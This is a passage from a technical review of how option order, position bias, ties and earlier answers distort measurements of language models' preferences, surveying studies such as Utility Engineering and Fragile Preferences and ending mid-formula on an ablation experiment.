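As in the earlier position-term model, swapping the summaries reverses the sign of β but not of θ, so β is a quarter of the difference between the two log-odds.

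The judges returned letters rather than probabilities, so β can't be calculated from a single pair. The software starts by drawing 300 guesses from a bell curve centered on zero. After each pair, it gives more weight to the guesses that better predict both verdicts. Ratings of the same summaries by eight people also help to estimate θ.

The counts give a rough check on the published estimates, because in this model the ratio of "first both times" to "second both times" results should be *e*^(4β). Solving for β gives −0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, close to the published values. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives −1.67 instead of −2.35, but that ratio uses only one "first both times" result and could easily be off by that much. The method can also misjudge large effects. In simulated data, it estimated 1.40 for a judge whose true term was 2.0. The exact size of Claude Haiku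 4.5's bias is therefore uncertain, though its direction is clear.

The judges' verdicts are nearly fixed at temperature 0, but the statistical model treats them as random draws. The estimates therefore reflect how easily position outweighs the quality differences among these particular summaries, and they may not match the log-odds of the judges' tokens.

The prompt also labeled the first summary's author "Assistant A" and the second's "Assistant B". Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as favoring the second position, but a preference for the letter B would have produced the same 794 results.

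Zhang and colleagues prove that you can't tell from forced-choice answers how often a judge would have called a tie. For example, a judge that picks A in 60% of forced choices might never call a tie if given the option, or might call one in half of the cases, and the forced-choice data would be the same.

### Other recent models

On questions with correct answers, order now makes little difference to the best models tested. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every exam question from the MMLU benchmark at A, then at B, C and D. When the models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst placements was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B but did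 not reduce GPT-5.2's. Language also affected the results, and GPT-5.2's gap with the same added sentence was 20.8 points in Chinese.

Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as almost immune to position bias. Preference tests often don't benefit from this, because the usual template requires a single-letter answer. Unlike exam questions, which have one best answer, a preference test may also offer two options that the model values about equally.

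*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of texts that were nearly equal by design. Both texts in a pair gave the same answer to a user's question and included the same advertisement, but in different positions. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the pairs on six criteria, such as how naturally the text read, and could declare a tie. Swapping the order of the texts produced inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the most stable model. Those figures include switches to or from a tie and any random variation, so the effect of order alone may be smaller.

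Order effects differ widely between models, even within one family. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented responses to the MT-Bench chat benchmark in both orders and measured how far the win rate for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. As the JEV results showed, the gap can be near zero even when many verdicts flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

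The direction can also vary within a single model. GPT-4o-mini strongly favored the second summary in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) its majority verdict favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, and unless each response appeared in both positions, the first responses may have been better on average. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) provides stronger evidence from one model. GPT-5 mini favored the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in an open format, but favored the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in a yes/no format. A correction estimated in one format could therefore make results in another less accurate.

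### Longer lists and rating scales

Order also affects answers when a model scores a single text. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a text and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. They listed the scores in ten orders: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and its rotations, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and the reverse of each. Every score appeared in every place twice, so a model that ignored order would choose the score in each place 20% of the time.

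On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time against 16.8% for the last, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Each score number moved with its description, so a preference for a particular number can't explain these results. They show an effect of position that is not confounded with an option's letter.

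Xu and colleagues found that the order of criteria also affected scores when one prompt asked about several, such as coherence and fluency. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. At most, moving a criterion within the list shifted its average score by 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

Testing every possible order of five scores would take 120 prompts, but a few orders were enough for most of the benefit, measured as closer agreement with human ratings. Among the models that gained from reordering, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Only models with a strong position bias improved much. A test of a model's own preferences has no human ratings to compare against, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many orders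 it would need. With two options, testing both orders takes only one extra query.

Changing the prompt controlled the position effect poorly compared with changing the order. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore the order, 99% of the effect remained. Asking for a step-by-step check left 92%, and giving worked examples for both ends of the scale left 66%. Changing the temperature made no clear difference.

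### When the effect grows

In a study first posted in 2024, Shi and colleagues found that model judges showed the strongest position bias when the two responses were close in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) restates this finding as a general property of model judges. Ai and colleagues' study is consistent with it, as they found a high rate of inconsistent verdicts on nearly identical texts.

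Close pairs can flip more often even when position bias is equally strong for all pairs. With a constant position term of 1, swapping the options changes the win rate by 46 percentage points when they score equally, but by only 4 percentage points when one scores 4 higher.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino varied the difficulty of the decision in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025). They gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with two possible answers, and asked every question with the answers in both orders. In the easiest version, the model also saw a passage that contained the correct answer. A harder version removed the passage. The hardest offered two irrelevant answers, so there was no good reason to choose either.

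They also used two English datasets based on human judgments. WebGPT contains pairs of answers that people rated for usefulness. Winning Arguments contains pairs of replies from a Reddit forum, where one reply in each pair changed the mind of the person who started the discussion. The models saw the two replies without the original post.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model chose the designated answer when it came first than when it came second. A negative number means the model chose it more often when it came second.

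| Model | With passage | No passage | Irrelevant answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

For every model, the position effect grew as the questions became harder, whether it favored the first option or the second. A constant bias toward one position could explain an effect that grows in one direction, but not one that reverses. Gemma-3-12B, Gemini 2 and Phi-4-14B all reversed direction among the three versions of the Italian questions, so their bias must have depended on the question.

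Some of the gaps reflect failures to answer as well as order effects. When both answers were irrelevant, about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were neither A nor B. Its figures are consistent with choosing the first option in roughly 65% of all its replies and the second in roughly 10%. The Italian prompts also always labelled the first option A, so the letter could have contributed here too.

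All five models favored the second reply in Winning Arguments, including the four that had favored the first answer in WebGPT. Labruna and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often comes second, as a rebuttal to a weaker one.

An earlier study of survey wording suggests the opposite. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), changed survey questions in five ways, including reversing the order of the options. The nine models they tested, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, were unlikely to change their answers significantly when they were initially more uncertain. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty from the models' original answers and pooled several kinds of rewording, whereas Labruna and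 colleagues created uncertainty by removing information.

### Position against content

A feature of the text can outweigh even a consistent position effect. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested this on Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. One document was an official guideline, and the other was a more recent team update. The model answered with the word itself rather than an option letter.

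Fitch crossed the order of the documents with the word that each recommended. Every pair of words therefore needed four prompts:

| First document | Second document | Log-odds of "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | *e*₁ |
| Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | *e*₂ |
| Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | *e*₃ |
| Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | *e*₄ |

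"Waterfall" came from the update in the top two rows and from the guideline in the bottom two, so the effect of the source is (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄)/4. "Waterfall" came second in the first and last rows, so the effect of position is (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄)/4. Any general preference for the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four numbers and cancels out in both formulas. In a pilot without this balancing, preferences for particular words created a false effect of 1.58.

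Across 13 pairs of words, the source shifted the log-odds by 1.054 in favor of the update, and position shifted them by 0.265 in favor of the first document. Alone, the source effect would lead the model to choose the update's word 74% of the time, and the position effect would lead it to choose the first document's word 57% of the time. The heading and the sentence both identified the document as a guideline or an update, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the source effect.

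The position effect favored the first document in all ten versions of the prompt, but its size ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 in log-odds depending on the wording. It was largest when the two documents had neutral headings and identical sentences apart from the recommended word. Replacing the neutral headings with "guideline" and "update" reduced it from 0.884 to 0.569. This suggests that position has less influence when the text gives the model other information to use, and because the effect is measured in log-odds, the reduction isn't just the result of probabilities approaching 0 or 1. But with a different sentence, the same change of headings increased the effect from 0.485 to 0.679, though this change was within the margin of error.

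These results come from one small model and a narrow set of project-management terms, so the four-to-one ratio between source and position may not hold elsewhere. Still, they complicate using a position term measured on one template to correct answers from another. Fitch concludes that the size of the effect is a property of the prompt template rather than of the model.

### What a swap test leaves open

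A swap test runs each query in a fresh context, so it cannot detect carry-over. A model might choose the poem over the program in both orders, but choose the program after a conversation about software.

A model can also choose the same option in both orders because of how the options are worded. Suppose a model likes detailed descriptions, and one option reads "write a poem" while the other reads "fix a program that crashes when a user uploads a large file". The model picks the program in both orders, just as it would if it preferred the task. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons can identify position bias but can't separate an option's quality from a bias toward one of its features, such as its level of detail. In 48 sets of real judgments, every possible size of that bias fit the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

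Separating the two requires describing the same option in different ways. Even small changes can matter. Tjuatja and colleagues found that typos and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers, significantly shifted the answers of all nine models they tested.

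## Whether an option order effect means indifference or a distorted preference

A swap test can show that a model's choice followed the order of the options, but not whether the order overrode a preference or the model had none. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which always picks "A" is indifferent and has no other way to answer. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) argue that order can make a model choose an option that it otherwise ranks lower. Averaging over both orders correctly gives an even split if the model is indifferent, but it may erase a preference if the model has one.

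### Always picking A as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 or a car. It answered "A" whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o chooses by content when it has a clear preference and picks "A" when it doesn't, as a person with no preference might if they had to pick a letter.

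On five random pairs per model where the model had no clear favorite, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Larger models showed the order effect less often.

Their main experiments put each sampled pair to the model 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order, and added up the answers. A model that always picks "A" therefore chooses each outcome ten times, which counts as a 50% preference. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to these percentages. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it places every outcome on one scale, but it treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve each time, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The model chooses whichever outcome draws the higher utility, so

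p(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, *x* wins 76% of the time. If both variances are 4, it wins only 64% of the time.

In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's majority choice on 92.0% of held-back pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. GPT-4o's choices were also far more lopsided. It chose the favored outcome 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the random respondent. The random respondent's figure is above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

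They base their argument for indifference on a second comparison, in which they fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Across a wide range of models, the utilities fitted with averaging predicted the held-out pairs much better. They call this strong evidence that the models were choosing the same letter regardless of order to convey indifference.

### Why a better fit does not settle the question

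The Thurstonian model has no term for position. Without averaging over both orders, "always A" counts as a 100% preference for whichever outcome came first, and these false preferences conflict with the rest of the data. Averaging removes them, so the fit should improve whether or not the language model was indifferent.

As the earlier poem example showed, a strong pull toward one position brings the average close to 50% even when the model has a preference. Real indifference also gives 50%, so the two cases look the same in a utility model fitted to the averages.

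The car example has the same weakness. A constant bias toward "A" would decide the close choices, while the content of the options would decide the lopsided ones. GPT-4o's answers fit this pattern. At $3,000, the model might value the car and the money equally, or it might mildly prefer the car but have a stronger bias toward "A".

Comparing GPT-4o with a random respondent doesn't settle this either. It shows that not all of GPT-4o's choices are noise, but the dispute concerns only the pairs on which the order decides the answer. A model's overall ranking could be good and still miss some real preferences.

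### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin and colleagues distinguish tie-breaking, where a model without a preference chooses by position, from distortion, where the order reverses a preference. They classify a pair of options by presenting it equally often in both orders, first at temperature 0 and then at temperature 1. The last column of the table states their definitions in terms of the position-term model, where *d* is the score difference between the options and *a* is the bias toward the first option.

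| Category | Temperature 0 | Share of choices at temperature 1 | Position-term model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option gets more than half | *d* outweighs *a* |
| Fragile | Same position in both orders | One option gets more than half | *a* outweighs *d*, but *d* is not zero |
| Indifferent | Same position in both orders | Each option gets half | *d* is zero |

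Their example gives option *a* a utility of 5, option *b* a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, even when it is *a*, although *b* has the higher utility. They then add random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility to represent temperature 1. Option *a* now wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Across both orders *b* wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the preference for *b*.

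Repeated answers at temperature 1 show which option has the higher total, including the position bonus, and by how much. The size of the difference is lost at temperature 0, the setting habitually used for precision.

Yin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model chose between two colors for a child's room. In the other, it read two résumés and chose the stronger job candidate. GPT-4o-mini had written the résumés, which covered four professions. Each task had four quality tiers, and both options always came from the same tier. The models answered with the name of the color or candidate, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the results.

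The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1. The résumé figures pool the four professions. The researchers later added Claude 4 Sonnet to the color task.

| Model and task | Best tier | Second | Third | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colors | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colors | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
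| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, colors | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colors | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

Every model favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though the models switched at different levels of quality. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed placeholder, where a model with no preference always picks the same position. If GPT-4o-mini picked the first option whenever it had no preference, it should have done so for two drab colors as well as for two attractive ones. It could still be indifferent within each pair, but then the quality of the options must affect how it breaks the tie.

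Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may judge options against a baseline learned in training, which would help a good first option and hurt a poor one. They concede that this explanation doesn't easily extend to choices among three options, where GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favored the middle one. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle color every time in the third tier.

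### How strong the hidden preferences were

To look for fragile preferences, the researchers collected 600 answers at temperature 1 for each of 12 color pairs and 12 résumé pairs. They found a significant preference in eight of the color pairs and five of the résumé pairs. In one of the clearest cases, Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time across both orders, but at temperature 0 it almost always chose whichever color came second. So when hot pink was listed first, it would pick burgundy, the color it chose less often at temperature 1.

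Order led a model to an option that was "strictly inferior" by the standard of the model's own choices at temperature 1. The researchers don't claim that burgundy is a worse color for a child's room. When they compared neighboring tiers to check their labels, models chose the higher tier significantly more often, and the researchers did not find models regularly preferring the lower one.

Most of the preferences were also slight. In five of the eight significant color pairs, the favorite got between 54% and 56% of the choices. The reported p-values for colors match one-sided tests, although no winner was predicted in advance. With two-sided tests, seven of the eight would still be significant, three of them by a wide margin: hot pink over burgundy, and Claude 3 Haiku's preferences for pale linen over oyster (64%) and black over hot pink (61%). The strongest résumé preference was Llama 3 8B's,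 at 66%.

The selection of pairs limits what these counts can show. The color experiment included only pairs where the model didn't consistently prefer either color, so the model's choices followed position in all 12 pairs at temperature 0 by design. Finding a hidden preference in eight of them shows that an order effect doesn't always mean indifference, but eight in 12 isn't an estimate of how often order effects hide a preference in general.

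A result of 50% doesn't establish indifference, though. If a model chooses the same position in 99% of answers, each option's overall share must be between 49% and 51%, whatever the model prefers. At temperature 1, position decided at least 99% of the answers in five combinations of model and résumé tier. Four of them showed no detectable preference in the 600-answer test, and the fifth gave 54%. By the definitions above, those four count as indifferent, but the test could hardly have detected a preference in them.

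Higher temperatures help only up to a point. With a preference of *d* = 0.5 and a position term of *a* = 5, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increases the preferred option's average share from 50.3% to 52.2%. Above about 3, the answers become so random that the share falls again, to 51.2% at temperature 10.

Averaging the raw choices can understate or hide a preference, as a comparison between male and female candidates shows. Among résumés in the second-best tier, GPT-4o-mini favored whichever candidate came second. It chose the first candidate 40.6% of the time when she had a woman's name and 6.2% when he had a man's name, so women won 67% of the choices over both orders. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a preference equivalent to about 76%, though this figure is only approximate because the data pool four professions and 16 pairs of names. In the weakest tier, the model chose the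 second candidate every time, so women and men each won exactly half the choices and any preference between them could not be detected.

A utility analysis would place two colors that split 54 to 46 very close together, and few researchers would object to calling that near-indifference. The substantive disagreement between Mazeika and colleagues and Yin and colleagues is about pairs with a strong position effect, where an average near 50% could hide a substantial preference.

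### Inconsistency that remains when the order is fixed

Both accounts assume that a model has one underlying ranking, whether or not option order obscures it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare all pairs within each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in danger from a runaway car, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings, and labelled the options with randomly chosen letters.

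They tested whether the answers satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses the poem over the program 70% of the time, and the program over the letter 60% of the time. The condition requires it to choose the poem over the letter at least 70% of the time. In general, if *p*ᵢⱼ and *p*ⱼₖ are both at least ½, then

*p*ᵢₖ ≥ max(*p*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼₖ).

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this, because the gap between the first and last item is the sum of the two smaller gaps. If the poem beat the letter only 65% of the time, the shortfall would be five percentage points. Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfall over all sets of three items, counting sets without a violation as zero.

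Random noise also produces some shortfalls, so they needed a benchmark. They ranked the items by average win rate, then fitted a curve that predicts the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their average win rates. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real answers had larger shortfalls than the simulated ones. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

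The excess persisted when the researchers ran the test separately for each wording and order. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the median excess over the eight conditions ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's excess was only 0.02 points. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level.

Fixing the order doesn't remove a position effect, however. In each condition, the item with the lower number in the dataset either always came first or always came second. Suppose the scores are 0 for the poem, 0.75 for the program and 1.5 for the letter, and the position term adds 1 to the score of whichever item comes first. If the items always appear in the order poem, program, letter, the model chooses the poem over the program 56% of the time, the program over the letter 56% of the time, and the letter over the poem 62% of the time.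 A single ranking combined with a constant pull toward the first place can therefore produce a cycle.

Pooling the two orders equally would prevent this kind of cycle, and the main analysis did pool them. But it also pooled the four wordings, which might have changed the scores. Together, the two analyses make it unlikely that a simple position effect explains everything. But neither rules out a position effect whose strength varies from pair to pair, which the color and résumé results suggest is possible.

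The test also doesn't rule out the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which gives each outcome its own variance. Chawla and colleagues assume that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Suppose two outcomes have means of 1 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.1, and a third has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The first beats the second 76% of the time and the second beats the third 62% of the time, but the first beats the third only 63% of the time, which violates the condition even though the means give a single ranking.

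Chawla and colleagues propose that a model instead draws on several internally consistent rankings. In their statistical model, some answers are coin flips, and each of the rest follows a Bradley–Terry rule for one ranking chosen at random. With up to five rankings, this usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and half-lives.

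The number of rankings varied widely. On the dilemmas, the best fit for Gemma 4 31B used one ranking, while GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of 3.9. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed 4.9, but that figure is less certain because the method became unreliable with five rankings in simulated data. Multiple rankings may also reflect something other than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks more like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that no evidence beyond the choices themselves confirms the rankings.

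If a model can have more than one preference ranking, an even split can have a cause other than indifference. The model might strongly prefer a poem to a program under one ranking and the program under another, and use each ranking half the time. It would then choose the poem about 50% of the time in each order. Multiple rankings alone don't explain a model that always picks "A", because that model chooses the poem 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. They could explain pairs where the model's choice varies even when the order stays the same.

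### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to measure the log-odds of the same option in both orders, for pairs where the model's choice follows position. If position adds a constant, an average near zero would support indifference. An average well away from zero would suggest a hidden preference, especially if it agreed with the ranking from the model's other choices. *JEV versus LLMs* obtained probabilities in both orders, and the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982. But JEV's position effects were small, so its results provide little evidence about models that always pick "A". Mazeika and colleagues and Yin and colleagues used sampled answers and did not report this test for their order-dependent pairs.

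Researchers can also let the model answer that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used this option to retest one of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They compared 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders and repeating each comparison three times. GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle, but favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without it.

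This is weaker support for the indifference account than it first appears. If GPT-4o were indifferent and simply favored one position, combining the two directions would have given every country the same score on the four-point scale, but the scores differed. Perhaps GPT-4o has weak preferences that it doesn't report when a neutral answer is available, or perhaps the forced choice created them. With only three repeats, noise may account for some of the differences. Khan and colleagues also scored the answers differently from the original study, averaging ratings where Mazeika and colleagues had fitted utility curves.

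*Mind the Gap* let 24 models give neutral answers. When the models compared abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were "Equal" or "Depends". Dropping those answers improved predictions of the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This is consistent with forced answers to the neutral comparisons carrying little information, but "Depends" may mean that the model needs more details, not that it is indifferent. Neither tie experiment checked whether the pairs that received neutral answers were the ones on which the model would otherwise choose by position.

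Even a stated lack of preference may not make a forced choice neutral. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to choose for an imaginary user. In one example, the user had no color preference, and the model had to pick a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case. Changing only the user's attitude to risk could still change the color the model picked. Across 477 test cases about colors and sounds, changing a supposedly unrelated trait moved the choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference. Ren and colleagues measured the shift separately for each option order and labeling before averaging, so opposite shifts couldn't cancel out.

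The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't measure the models' own preferences. But it suggests that irrelevant details elsewhere in the prompt, like the wording of the options, could produce what looks like a preference in a swap test, even when indifference is declared.

Sweetening, which means gradually improving one option, can test for indifference without access to probabilities. A model that is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders, assuming it values the extra $100. If the model still always picks "A", then either position outweighs the small improvement or the model has no clear preference between the car and a whole range of sums. The log-odds of choosing the money could help distinguish these explanations. They would rise steadily with the sum if position had a constant effect, whereas they would stay flat until the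 sum left that range if the model picked "A" whenever it had no clear preference.

The sums at which the choice switches also give an estimate of the preference. Suppose the model starts choosing the money over the car at $2,500 when the money comes first, but only at $9,000 when it comes second. If the value of a sum of money grows with its logarithm, and position adds a constant to the value of whichever option comes first, the true point of indifference is the geometric mean of the two sums, about $4,700. At $3,000 this model prefers the car, even though it answers "A" in both orders.

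Those invented switching points fit GPT-4o's answers at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 perfectly, but on the same assumptions, so does any point of indifference between about $1,700 and $5,500. Mazeika and colleagues' example is therefore a sweetening test whose steps are too large to show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. To measure how models discount the future, they used a finer series of sums elsewhere, offering models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay, and estimated where the choice switched. A similar series run separately in each order could test their explanation of order effects.

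## Experiments that fix the model's earlier answer

When a model nearly always gives the same first answer, researchers can learn little from ordinary conversations about how a different first answer would have affected the next one. They can instead write each possible first answer into the context, as Kang did, and compare how the model continues.

Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The other three were base models, trained only to predict text.

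### Changing one word of the conversation

Armstrong chose 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each entity had six yes/no questions. For chess, they included whether it is a sport, whether it is dangerous and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong asked each of the 15 possible pairs of questions in both orders, which gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in all.

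The system prompt cast the model as a random adult in a brief opinion survey and asked it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The first question followed, then an answer inserted as the model's own turn, then the second question. Each pair of questions had two versions, one with "Yes" as the inserted answer and one with "No". The versions differed only in that one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

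As in the repetition model, the coupling of a pair is the resulting shift in log-odds:

coupling = (log-odds of Yes to question 2 after a Yes) − (log-odds of Yes to question 2 after a No).

In an invented example, a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" If it answers Yes to the second question 38% of the time after a Yes to the first and 62% of the time after a No, the two log-odds are −0.49 and 0.49, and the coupling is −0.98. The minus sign means that a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second less likely.

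A shift like that can be reasonable. Suppose half of all adults take chess seriously, and 80% of them call it a sport while 30% call it mainly a hobby. In the other half, 20% call it a sport and 70% call it mainly a hobby. Someone who says chess is a sport then has an 80% chance of belonging to the serious half, so the chance that they call it mainly a hobby is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. For someone who says chess is not a sport, the chance is 0.62. A perfect simulation of a random adult would therefore have a coupling of −0.98, even if no real respondent's first answer influenced their second. This justification is much weaker in a test of the model's own preferences, where there is no unknown respondent to identify.

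Coupling also does not measure carry-over from the first question itself, because that question appears in both versions and its effect cancels. Suppose that mentioning sport made a model less likely to call chess a hobby, by the same amount after either answer. The coupling would be zero, even though the model would answer the second question differently if asked it alone.

### When a Yes makes the next Yes less likely

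In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by between 0.06 and 0.22 on average, ignoring direction. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 0.71.

The smaller averages partly reflect saturation. Armstrong found that the instruction-tuned models gave their standalone answers to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 in 67% of pairs. At that level, even a large shift in log-odds barely changes the probability. Kang had found saturation in one small model, and these results show it is common in others too, at least for short yes/no questions.

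More surprisingly, an earlier Yes often pushed the next answer toward No. Coupling was positive for every pair in Qwen3-0.6B but for only 12% of pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model Kang had used. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, it was positive for fewer than half of the pairs.

The pattern in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rules out plain repetition as a general account, because no rate of copying can produce it. If a model copied its first answer at a fixed rate *r*, coupling would always be positive, and switching the first answer from No to Yes would raise the probability of a second Yes by exactly *r*. Qwen3-0.6B's results are consistent with such copying, with *r* at about 0.71. Its standalone leanings were also weak, with probabilities below 0.9 for nearly every pair.

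The sign of a coupling depends on how the question is worded, so it would also be wrong to read a negative coupling as a contradiction. If the second chess question were "Is chess more than a hobby?", the same opinions would make the coupling positive. For some of Armstrong's pairs, such as whether a tomato is a fruit and whether it is a vegetable, opposite answers make sense. For others, such as whether most politicians are honest and whether they are trustworthy, a negative coupling would be odd. The percentages pool all of these pairs, so they don't show how often a shift went against the meaning of the questions.

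The meaning of the questions can't explain the differences between models, though, because all the models answered the same questions. Saying that the model wants to be consistent is therefore too simple, because it doesn't explain why one model moves toward Yes on every pair and another moves toward No on most of them.

### How the first answer reaches the second

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Armstrong's two versions are identical up to the inserted answer, so the effect must start in that token's vector and reach the second answer through the attention heads.

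Armstrong first isolated what the answer changes. For a question *q*, the commitment direction at a given layer is

*d*(*q*) = *h*(Yes) − *h*(No),

where *h* is the vector at the answer token. The second question hasn't appeared yet at this point, so *d* depends only on the first question and its answer.

Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have a more positive coupling. Armstrong measured how similar the directions were by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The rank correlation between this similarity and the coupling was between 0.43 and 0.85 across the 22 models, measured on entities that were not used to choose the layer. It remained between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong adjusted for the similarity of the text and of the model's state before it answered, since similar wording could explain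 some of the correlation.

To find out when later tokens pick up the information, Armstrong added *d* to the answer token in the "No" version, one layer at a time. Adding it at the very start of the network reproduces the whole coupling, since this turns the No into a Yes. Adding it further in has less effect, because later tokens have already picked up information from the original No. The change kept nearly its full effect until 35–65% of the way through the layers in the Qwen models, but its effect began to fall at 15–30% in the other three families.

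Finally, Armstrong tried to remove the effect. Averaging the commitment directions of many questions gave one shared direction per layer, which Armstrong scaled to a unit vector *u*. The intervention, known as ablation, replaces each token's vector *h* with

*h* − ((*h* · *u*) − *m*)*u*,

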